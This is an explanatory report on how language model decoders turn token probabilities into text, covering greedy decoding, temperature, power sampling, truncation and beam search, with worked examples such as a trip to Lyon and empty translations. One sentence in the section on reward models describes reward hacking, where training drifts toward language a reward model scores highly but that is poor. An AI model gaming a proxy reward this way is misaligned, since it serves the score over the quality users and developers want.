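# Decoding, Sampling Temperature and Search: How Language Model Probabilities Become Choices

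## What a language model outputs and what a decoder does with it

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. A separate procedure, the decoder, uses those probabilities to choose the text that a user reads. The simplest decoders take the most probable piece at every step, or draw one at random in proportion to its probability. Others generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score, or search through a tree of partial answers.

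One model can reliably give different answers to the same question under two different decoders, so the distinction between model and decoder matters when somebody asks what a system prefers. Most discussions of language models skip this distinction, usually without harm. The decoder can also affect the quality of the answers. In *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) tested several decoders at a highly random setting, using a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on MATH500 problems. Ordinary sampling got 53.0% of the problems right, and their own decoder got 71.6% with no extra training or outside checker.

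### Tokens, scores and probabilities

Models work in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. One special token marks the end of a text. At each step the network reads the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, $y_{<t}$, and computes a real number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. They can be negative and they don't add up to anything in particular, so a function called the softmax converts them into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit $s(v)$ and divides by the total:

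$$p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(s(v))}{\sum_{u}\exp(s(u))}$$

Ji and colleagues use a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 3, 2 and 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. Adding 5 to all three scores would not change these probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

The chain rule of probability then gives a whole text its probability. Multiply the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

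$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This identity is exact, so a network that scores only one next token at a time determines a probability for every finite text, including texts whose probability nobody will ever compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens.

Training adjusts the network so that the texts in the training data get high probability, but choosing which text to output requires a further decision rule. Eikema and Aziz (2021) write in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* that this kind of training "is oblivious to our desire to form predictions".

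### A trip to Lyon

A small example shows how much the rule can matter. Someone asks a model how to get to Lyon. The answer has two steps, a means of travel and then a wording. "Train" has probability 0.6, followed by one of three wordings with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. "Plane" has probability 0.4, followed by one of two wordings with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The chain rule gives five complete texts:

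| Text | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Train, wording 1 | 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Train, wording 2 | 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Train, wording 3 | 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Plane, wording 1 | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Plane, wording 2 | 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It picks "train" (0.6 against 0.4), then wording 1 (0.4 against 0.3), and ends with a text of probability 0.24. But the most probable complete text, which statisticians call the mode, is the first plane wording at 0.36. Greedy decoding can't reach it, having dropped the plane at the first step. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) describes the general problem as getting stuck on a low-probability path after a first token that looked good locally. Here the train's larger share spreads over three wordings, while nearly all of the plane's share sits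 on one. (Finding the mode of a real model takes a search, which is a subject of its own.)

Both rules read the same table correctly. One of them sends the traveller to the station and the other to the airport.

### Decoders and policies

*A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (Choi, Cho and Lee, 2022) defines a decoder as a function that takes the model's distribution $p$ over texts and returns another distribution $q$ over texts. The output text is a random draw from $q$. The definition also covers deterministic rules such as greedy decoding, which returns a $q$ with all its probability on a single text.

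The distribution $q$, which the model and decoder produce together, is the policy. Usage varies. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a policy as a distribution over completions with the model's own parameters, without mentioning the decoder. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) defines a "generator" that depends on the input, the model and extra settings such as the number of samples. The wider sense is the appropriate one for distinguishing the model's contribution from the decoder's.

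Plain sampling draws each next token with the probability that the model gives it. Practitioners call this sampling at temperature 1, because temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and a value of 1 leaves them unchanged. By the chain rule, the result is an exact draw from the model's distribution over whole texts, so $q = p$. Plain sampling is still a decoding rule that somebody chose, even though it leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Welleck and colleagues list it as "ancestral sampling" in the same table as greedy decoding, and Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, introduce it as "pure sampling", one of two ways to use the same likelihoods.

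In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, Hewitt notes that people rarely sample open-ended text directly from a model's probabilities. He suggests this is because training pushes a model to put a little probability on nearly everything, including nonsense. Nucleus sampling, a common remedy, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold and discards the rest. In Hewitt's example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives "is" over 95% of the probability after the words "My name". Nucleus sampling with a 95% threshold then discards every alternative, including "was" and the comma, although the model gave them some probability.

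Some properties, such as whether a generated text ever ends, depend on the model and decoder together. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) studied texts that never end. Suppose the end-of-text token has probability 0.1 at every step and some other token always has a higher probability. Plain sampling stops after ten tokens on average, but greedy decoding never stops because the end token is never the most probable. Choi and colleagues restate the general theorem that an ordinary softmax model can generate text forever under greedy decoding, nucleus sampling or beam search (which extends several partial texts at once), even if every text in its training data was finite.

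### Base models, aligned models and reward

A base model has been trained only to predict text. An aligned model is a base model trained further to shape its answers. This further training can be instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests with good replies, or reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of answers that receive high scores.

The score often comes from a reward model, a trained function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Developers need such a stand-in because, as *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) notes, nobody observes human reward directly. What they can collect is comparisons. People see two answers to one prompt and pick the better, and training fits the reward model $r$ to those picks through the Bradley–Terry formula:

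$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))\big)}$$

A one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. As with logits, only the differences between scores affect the probabilities.

A system optimises a number called the proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, the quality that the designers care about. Welleck and colleagues identify two substitutions. A reward function replaces what users find acceptable, and a learned scorer replaces the reward function. Either step can go wrong. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes the typical failure, usually called reward hacking, in which training drifts towards language that the reward model scores highly but that is poor or unnatural.

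Developers therefore put a leash on the training. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, the new policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, often the instruction-tuned one, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The average runs over texts drawn from $\pi$ itself, which is to say over plain samples. On paper, then, this training optimises the policy that plain sampling produces. Anyone who afterwards runs the finished model greedily is using a different policy, one whose reward the formula never measured.

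### KL divergence

The penalty term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. For a policy $q$ and a model $p$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. The Lyon model recommends the train with probability 0.6. If a policy raises this to 0.9 without changing the relative frequencies of the wordings within each recommendation, every train text becomes 1.5 times as likely and every plane text a quarter as likely, so the divergence is $0.9 \ln 1.5 + 0.1 \ln 0.25 \approx 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226$ nats. If the policy always recommends the train, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.6) \approx 0.51$ nats.

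The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping them in the example changes the result from 0.226 to 0.311. If the policy never produces some text that the model allows, the swapped version is infinite, while the original stays finite. The training objective above puts the policy first.

Plain sampling also maximises an objective. Kempton and Burrell cite a standard lemma that, of all distributions, the model's own is the only one that maximises entropy (a measure of spread) plus average log-probability under the model. This sum is the KL divergence from the model's distribution with its sign reversed, and that divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) follows the same line as Ji and colleagues, deriving greedy decoding, softmax sampling and nucleus sampling as special cases of one objective. Because an objective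 can be written down for all of these rules, we can infer very little about a system's goals from the fact that one exists.

### What would count as a preference

In economics, the random-utility model of choice assumes that a person assigns a utility to each option, random noise is added to the utilities, and the person picks the option with the highest result. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that softmax sampling is mathematically equivalent to this model, with the logits as utilities and the temperature as the size of the noise. The equivalence holds for any set of logits, including those of an untrained network with random weights, so it gives a way to measure a preference if one exists, but it isn't evidence that one does. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge this and treat the stability of the choices as a matter for experiment.

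This report uses a stricter working definition of a preference, as a ranking of outcomes that the output follows across changes of situation. If a system recommends the train to Lyon because it ranks fast journeys first, it should change its recommendation when the line closes and still recommend the train when somebody lists the plane first. If it recommends the train because "train" is the more common word after "Lyon", it may well keep recommending the train after the line closes and switch to the plane when the plane is listed first.

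Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use the same idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat would carry on as before if its heater started cooling the room, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when its design process is included. They say the same of most reinforcement learning policies once training has frozen them. A language model is a less clear case, since a prompt can describe the changed situation and the frozen network can respond to the description, which also makes the definition testable.

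Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between two investments, each with a stated return and risk, and had the models answer with a single letter. Every model favoured an investment that was better on both counts. Rankings over sets of three were consistent in 86% to 100% of the cases that could be scored. However, these results average over both orders of presentation, which removes a large bias. When the two options were identical, nine of the twelve models put nearly all their probability on one letter. Adding a third option worse than both also shifted the odds between the original two, although the order of preference mostly held.

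A model can choose consistently under one prompt and inconsistently under another. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered a small Qwen model $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. With no deadline in the prompt, its choice was stable when the order of the options was swapped. With a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option could meet, the model picked the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended on the order of the options. Several frontier models chose correctly in 95% to 100% of the deadline cases. A model may also have more than one preference ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found across seven models and four tasks that a mixture of several consistent orderings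 often explained contradictory choices better than one ordering with noise.

When a system's outputs are systematically better by some measure, such as being more often correct or more polite, training may have led the model to give good outputs higher probabilities than bad ones. The decoder may instead have favored the good outputs, through a search rule or a reward model that was never part of the language model. The improvement may also depend on both the model's probabilities and the decoder, as the endless texts do.

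Machine translation models had several well-known defects, which most explanations attributed to the model or its training. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued that most of the evidence came from a single decoder, which searches for the most probable translation, and that this decoder caused some of the defects. The most probable translations had such low probabilities that which one ranked first was close to arbitrary. A decoder that drew on the whole distribution produced competitive translations from the same models.

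## Temperature and greedy decoding

Temperature is a number $T$ that sets how strongly a decoder favours the tokens that the model already rates highly. The decoder raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{p(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/T}}{\sum_{u} p(u \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/T}}$$

Temperature sampling divides every logit by $T$ before the softmax. At $T=1$, this is plain sampling. Higher values flatten the probabilities and lower values sharpen them. As $T$ approaches 0, all the probability moves to the most probable token, so greedy decoding is the limiting case of temperature sampling.

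Suppose somebody asks a model to choose between two options, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.55 and the second 0.45. The odds are about 1.22 to 1, and temperature raises those odds to the power $1/T$:

| Temperature | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
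| approaching 0 | 1 | 0 |

If a thousand people ask this question, plain sampling gives about 450 of them the second option, while greedy decoding gives everyone the first. Greedy decoding would produce the same thousand answers if the model's probabilities were split 99 to 1, so greedy outputs show which option is more probable but not by how much. The two logits here differ by only 0.2, so a small change to the prompt, such as listing the options in the other order, could reverse all thousand greedy answers.

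If a decoder always emits the same text, its KL divergence from the model is $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that text. This is 0.60 nats for the 55% option and 0.01 nats for a 99% option. Greedy decoding therefore departs further from the model's distribution when the top option has a lower probability.

Greedy decoding is still reasonable when the aim is to be right as often as possible. If 0.55 is a good estimate of the chance that the first of two options is correct, always choosing it is right 55% of the time, while sampling is right only 50.5% of the time. The model ranks the options, but whoever chose the decoder set that aim. It makes less sense when there is no single correct answer, as with suggesting baby names, where a greedy system would give the same name to every family that entered the same prompt.

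### Tokens and whole texts

The formula above sharpens each next-token distribution separately. The same power can also apply to whole texts:

$$p_T^{\text{text}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^{1/T}}$$

It's easy to assume that the two amount to the same thing, since the probability of a text is just a product of token probabilities. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call this a common misconception and prove that it is false. The trip to Lyon shows the difference at $T=0.5$, where both rules square probabilities:

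| Text | Model ($T=1$) | $T=0.5$ per token | $T=0.5$ per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train, wording 1 | 0.24 | 0.326 | 0.227 |
| Train, wording 2 | 0.18 | 0.183 | 0.128 |
| Train, wording 3 | 0.18 | 0.183 | 0.128 |
| Plane, wording 1 | 0.36 | 0.304 | 0.511 |
| Plane, wording 2 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Any train text | 0.60 | 0.692 | 0.483 |

Per-token temperature raises the probability of the train, while per-text temperature makes the plane the most likely choice. As $T$ approaches 0, per-token temperature always gives train wording 1 and per-text temperature always gives plane wording 1.

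The difference comes from the rescaling. The squares of the three train wordings' probabilities (0.4, 0.3 and 0.3) add up to 0.34, and the squares of the two plane wordings' probabilities (0.9 and 0.1) add up to 0.82. The per-token rule makes the probabilities sum to one after each word, so it divides the squared train probabilities by 0.34 and the squared plane probabilities by 0.82. This nearly triples the train values but raises the plane values by only about a fifth. The per-text rule squares the probabilities of the five complete texts and divides them all by the same number, so the train gets a smaller share because its probability is spread over three wordings.

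Kempton and Burrell call this effect local normalization distortion. They show that per-token temperature sampling maximises the sum of three terms: entropy, the average log-probability under the model multiplied by $1/T$, and a term that comes from the step-by-step rescaling. The rescaling term is unrelated to any sensible goal for a decoder. Per-text temperature maximises the same sum without that term.

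The distortion can be large. Kempton and Burrell generated a thousand pairs of 100-token texts with Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta, at a mild per-token temperature of 0.91. In half of the pairs, the relative probability of the two texts differed from its value under per-text temperature by a factor of at least 74. In a tenth, the factor was about 38,000 or more. Practitioners more often use temperatures of 0.7 or 0.8, where Kempton and Burrell expect the distortion to be larger.

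In the Lyon example, greedy decoding always emits a text of probability 0.24, so its divergence from the model's distribution is 1.43 nats. Always emitting the mode would give a divergence of 1.02 nats, the smallest possible for a rule that emits one fixed text. Neither rule is close to the model's distribution for long texts. For a text of 100 tokens with an average log-probability of $\ln 0.6$, the divergence is already 51 nats.

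### Sampling from a power of the model

Per-text temperature requires a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it directly for a real model, but Karan and Du approximated it. They write $\alpha$ for $1/T$ and call the target $p^\alpha$ the power distribution. Their best results came with $\alpha=4$, a per-text temperature of 0.25.

Their sampler is a form of Metropolis–Hastings, a standard method for drawing from a distribution when only relative probabilities are available. It first writes a block of 192 tokens with ordinary low-temperature sampling. Then it picks a random position in the text so far, regenerates everything after that position, and replaces the old text $y$ with the new text $y'$ with probability

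$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y')^{\alpha}\, g(y \mid y')}{p(y)^{\alpha}\, g(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

where $g$ is the probability that the regeneration step would propose one text from the other. After ten such attempts the sampler adds another block. On MATH500 this generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The procedure uses no reward model and no answer checker, so the ranking of texts comes entirely from the language model.

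Karan and Du compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates a group of answers to each problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The GRPO training used mathematics problems only. These are the percentages correct for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, on HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and on GPQA Diamond (198 hard science questions):

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
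|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Per-token temperature 0.25 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Ordinary low temperature accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained on MATH500, and the per-text correction adds the other 5.8. The most striking gap between power sampling and reinforcement learning was on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, where power sampling scored 73.2% and GRPO 13.4%. But that model scored 21.3% before the GRPO training, so the training had damaged its coding. Power sampling has a firmer advantage in variety. When Karan and Du counted a MATH500 problem as solved if any of several samples was right, it beat GRPO for every number of samples above one.

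Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, found an exact link between the two kinds of temperature. The next-token probability under the power distribution is proportional to $p(v)^\alpha \, \zeta(v)$, where $\zeta(v)$ is the sum of the probabilities of every continuation after token $v$, each raised to the power $\alpha$. Power sampling is therefore low-temperature sampling with a look-ahead. In the Lyon example, the values of $\zeta$ are the earlier 0.34 for the train and 0.82 for the plane. Multiplying them by the squared first-step probabilities gives $0.36 \times 0.34 = 0.1224$ for the train and $0.16 \times 0.82 = 0.1312$ for the plane, so the train's share is 48.3%, as in the table. Ji and colleagues estimated $\zeta$ from eight trial continuations for each of eight candidate tokens. They got 75.8% on MATH500 with the same Qwen model, taking 0.22 minutes per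 problem compared with 2.5 for the Metropolis–Hastings sampler.

Ji and colleagues illustrate why looking ahead in this way should improve reasoning with a model that can plan (probability 0.4) or guess (0.6) when asked for 2 + 2. Planning leads to the right answer 95% of the time, while guessing splits 55 to 45 between two outcomes. Sampling each token at temperature 0.25 picks the guess about 84% of the time, whereas the power distribution puts 55% of its probability on the correct planned text alone. The benefit depends on the better strategy also having the more concentrated outcomes. If the guess instead led to one particular wrong answer 95% of the time, the power distribution would put about 83% on that wrong answer. Power sampling favors outputs the model is confident in, so it helps to the extent that the model's confidence tracks correctness.

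### Later tests of power sampling

Two papers from October 2026 raise doubts about what the method does. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that existing samplers don't reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. The Metropolis–Hastings version behaves like hill climbing, accepting a change when the new text is more probable. Another version keeps a population of 64 partial texts, which by the end of generation shared only six distinct beginnings. A much cruder procedure generated 16 texts at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. It did about as well on mathematics, scoring 70.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B against 70.6% for the population sampler, but somewhat worse on GPQA.

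Talwar and colleagues then tested whether getting closer to the power distribution would improve results. The power distribution is the optimum of reward training with a KL penalty when the reward is $\beta(\alpha-1)\ln p(y \mid x)$, the model's own log-probability times a constant, so they trained models on that reward to approximate the distribution directly. For an instruction-tuned Qwen model, this gave the best scores of any method they tried, 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA. For Phi-3.5-mini, it scored below the population sampler on MATH500. The base Qwen model collapsed into producing very short texts, which tend to be more probable because each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one. The approximate samplers avoid this collapse only because they don't match the power distribution accurately.

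Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, reran the original sampler on newer models. On MATH-500, it scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than ordinary sampling, which was 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Their baseline was stronger than the one in the table above because they sampled at temperature 0.6, which already gives some of the benefit of sharpening. On the AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, the method brought no consistent improvement. With Qwen3-4B-Base, it solved 9.6% of the 2024 problems and 13.8% of the 2025 problems. Greedy decoding solved 16.7% and 13.3%, and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved about 23% in both years. Each year has only 30 problems, so the small differences mean little, but the gap to reinforcement learning is large.

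They also traced most of the gain from reinforcement learning to a small share of tokens. They let the base model write each answer, but wherever its most probable next token differed from the trained model's, they substituted the trained model's choice. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain on 120 AIME problems, raising accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%. When they kept the trained model's opening word but used the base model's top token wherever the two differed later, accuracy reached only 14.7%.

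Per-token temperature could not have supplied those tokens, because raising probabilities to a power preserves their order. Per-text temperature can change the order, as it does with the train and the plane. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the power distribution mostly departs from the base model at a few points where the model is unsure, which resembles the sparse pattern that Zhang and colleagues found. But the look-ahead evidently did not make the useful changes on the AIME problems, so for these small models, reinforcement learning did more than sharpen preferences that the base model already had.

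Lowering the temperature can reduce the accuracy of a model already trained with GRPO. When Ji and colleagues lowered such a model's per-token temperature to 0.25, its MATH500 score fell from 49.2% to 41.2%. Power sampling raised the score by at most one point.

### Cutting off the tail

Practitioners often combine temperature with truncation, which removes unlikely tokens at each step and rescales the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold $p$. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. If that fraction is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.09 when the top token has probability 0.9, and 0.005 when it has probability 0.05.

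These methods were developed to address a practical problem with the models of their time. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) proposed nucleus sampling. According to Kempton and Burrell's summary, it found that greedy decoding and beam search tended to produce accurate but repetitive or dull text, while plain sampling could produce text "incoherent and almost unrelated to the context". Sharpening a base model's distribution can still increase repetition. In Zhang and colleagues' AIME runs, the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% under ordinary sampling to 13.1% under power sampling.

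Hewitt attributes the incoherence to smoothing. Older language models counted word sequences, and their designers deliberately spread a little probability over sequences that the counts had missed. Training leads neural networks to do something similar, because the penalty for a word that does occur grows without limit as its predicted probability approaches zero. Smoothing does little harm when a model scores existing text, but a great deal when it generates text. If 1% of the probability at each step sits on nonsense, fewer than one sample in a hundred gets through 500 tokens without any. One bad token can also create a context unlike anything in the training data, which makes the model's later predictions worse.

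On this account, truncation corrects the model's probability estimates by removing probability assigned only as a hedge, without judging which sensible texts are better. The common truncation methods fit the account's predictions to varying degrees.

This kind of correction should remove only nonsense, but top-p often removes more. For example, it removed the alternatives to "is" after "My name", even though they had far more probability than smoothing would give them. Hewitt treats this as a defect of top-p and proposes eta-sampling, which keeps tokens above a fixed probability threshold but lowers that threshold when the distribution is flat. Human raters found its long continuations more plausible than those of top-p. Min-p also lowers its threshold on flat distributions, so part of the same reasoning applies to it.

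The correction should also roughly preserve the relative probabilities of sensible texts. It does so if every step contains the same small share of nonsense, because removing it then rescales every step by about the same amount. Kempton and Burrell give an example where this fails badly. A model continues "The cat sat on" with "a fence" at probability 0.01, and the decoder keeps the top two tokens at each step. Discarding the excluded texts and rescaling the remainder once would raise the probability of "a fence" to 0.038. Rescaling at each step raises it to 0.125, because the model spreads its probability widely after "a". The top two tokens there hold only a fifth of the probability, and the other four fifths are very unlikely to all be smoothing.

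In their measurements on Llama 2-7B, top-k with $k=5$ changed the relative probability of two texts by a median factor of about 5,600, compared with 1.3 for nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.96. Hewitt's reading therefore fits light nucleus sampling fairly well but doesn't fit severe top-k at all.

A belief about language also shouldn't depend on what the text is for, so someone who sets a low threshold for a legal summary and a high one for a poem is expressing a preference about variety. Temperature is even harder to treat as a correction, because it removes nothing and changes the odds between good options. The idea of a correction is also less clear for an aligned model, because its developers have deliberately used reward training to move it away from the distribution of human text that truncation would recover.

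### Nearly fixed answers at temperature 1

A temperature of 1 doesn't guarantee varied output. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) tested six models from 2024 at that setting. They told a model how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100 flips. Then they simulated ten flips of a coin with the predicted bias, gave the model the new result, and repeated the process many times.

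Psychologists use chains like this to uncover people's prior expectations. If each answer is a random draw from what the person believes after seeing the flips, the chain settles into the same distribution wherever it starts. An earlier study had found that language model chains ended at coins that always or never land heads, which seemed to reveal a strange prior. Cui and Yu pointed out that a fixed rule would produce the same result. For example, a model might always predict 70 heads in 100 flips after seeing seven in ten. Eventually chance produces ten heads or none, the model predicts 100 or 0, and the chain can't leave that state. The probability of ending at all heads then equals the share of heads at the start.

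GPT-4o-mini followed this pattern closely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B settled into the same distribution from every starting point, and for the two Claude models that distribution centred on a fair coin. When Cui and Yu asked for the life expectancy of a man of a given age, all the models behaved like random samplers. The same model can therefore look nearly deterministic on one question and random on another without any change to the decoder.

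Since temperature 1 doesn't change the model's probabilities, any near-certainty in these answers comes from the model. However, the test is indirect, because a model whose guesses vary but average 70 after seven heads would produce the same dependence on the starting point, as long as it predicted 100 after ten heads and 0 after none. Reading the token probabilities directly, as Buchanan and Foster did for their investment choices, avoids this ambiguity.

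## Beam search and exact search in machine translation

As per-text temperature approaches 0, all the probability moves to the mode. Translation systems have traditionally looked for the mode directly, using beam search. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) traces this procedure to work by Lowerre in 1976.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, called the beam width. At each step it extends every partial text by every token in the vocabulary, scores each result by summing its tokens' log-probabilities, and keeps the highest-scoring results, up to the beam width. Finished texts keep their scores and remain in the ranking with the partial ones. The search stops when the highest-scoring text is finished.

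In the Lyon example, we can treat each wording as one token. A beam of width 1 is the same as greedy decoding, so it returns the first train wording, which has probability 0.24. A beam of width 2 keeps both "train" and "plane" after the first step, extends them to all five complete texts, and returns the most probable one, the first plane wording, at 0.36.

A width of 2 is enough here because there are only two ways to begin. Suppose instead that the train had probability 0.4, a bus had 0.35 split equally between two wordings, and the plane had 0.25 with a single wording. The plane text would be the mode, but a beam of width 2 would drop it at the first step.

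No known method efficiently finds the mode of every model. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that finding the mode is NP-hard by building a model around a logical formula with $m$ yes-or-no variables. The model is easy to sample from. It generates $m$ random bits, then stops if they satisfy the formula and otherwise adds one more random bit. Each satisfying text has probability $2^{-m}$ and any other text has half that, so finding the mode would also show whether the formula has a solution, a problem known to be NP-hard.

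### Wider beams and worse translations

In the statistical translation systems that preceded neural networks, a wider beam usually found translations with higher model scores, and these were usually better translations. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) found that this no longer held for neural systems. It tested eight language pairs and measured quality with BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation. For almost every pair, quality peaked at some beam width and then fell. The best width ranged from 4 (Czech to English) to about 30 (English to Romanian). Dividing each translation's log-probability by its length moved most of the peaks to between 30 and 50, but quality still fell beyond them. It fell mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations.

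This left open what an exact search would return. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) ran one in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. Each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one, so once a partial text is less probable than some finished text, all its continuations will be too. They used beam search to get a first finished translation, then explored the tree of possible translations depth-first, abandoning every branch whose probability fell below that of the best finished translation so far. At each step they tried the end token first, which often raised this cutoff early in the search.

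They translated 2,169 English sentences from a 2015 news test set into German:

| Search | BLEU | Missed the best-scoring text | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Stahlberg and Byrne found that for over half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the end token. This happened more often with long sentences, and with nearly every sentence above 40 tokens. In a larger, highly tuned model, the share fell to 25.8%. A beam of width 100 took ten times as long as one of width 10 and still failed to find the most probable translation 53.6% of the time. They concluded that neural translation "requires just the right amount of beam search errors".

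### How an empty text becomes the mode

Suppose a model is translating a ten-word sentence. At the first step it gives a probability of 0.001 to the end token, which would produce an empty translation. Otherwise it writes ten words, choosing each from three equally probable synonyms. There are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ full translations, each with a probability of about 0.000017. The empty translation is the mode, about 59 times as probable as any particular full translation, even though plain sampling would produce a full translation 999 times in 1,000.

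A six-word sentence would have only 729 full translations, each with a probability of about 0.0014, and the mode would be one of them. The probability of an empty output is the same in both cases, and only the number of good alternatives differs.

The ten-word example also shows how a wider beam can make the output worse. After six words there are 729 possible partial translations, all more probable than the empty text. A beam of width 729 or less has dropped the empty text by then and returns a full translation. A beam of width 730 still holds it. At the seventh word, the probability of every partial translation falls to about 0.0005, so the empty text becomes the most probable candidate and the search returns it.

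KL divergence does not indicate this problem. Always emitting the empty text has a lower divergence from the model's distribution (6.9 nats) than always emitting one particular full translation (11.0 nats).

In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) report how a model translated a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. (MAP, or maximum a posteriori, is the usual name for decoding that seeks the most probable output.) The model's most probable translation was empty, with a log-probability of −7.91, or about 1 in 2,700. The most probable twelve-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people," with a log-probability of −9.60, or about 1 in 15,000.

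### Competing explanations

Stahlberg and Byrne blamed a bias in the model towards short texts. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, exact search still returned many that were much too short. When they fixed the length to that of the beam search output, exact search matched beam search at 37.0 BLEU, and when they used the length of the human translation, it reached 37.9. These runs were slow, so the scores cover only the 48% of sentences that finished. Finding more probable texts therefore did not lower BLEU once the length was right. Dividing log-probability by length raised the exact search score from 27.2 to 36.4, still slightly below ordinary beam search.

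One proposed cause, which Stahlberg and Byrne attribute to Murray and Chiang, is that a model trained one token at a time has difficulty budgeting probability for all the words still to come. The model in the ten-word example has no such difficulty, and its samples are almost always the right length, but its most probable output is still empty.

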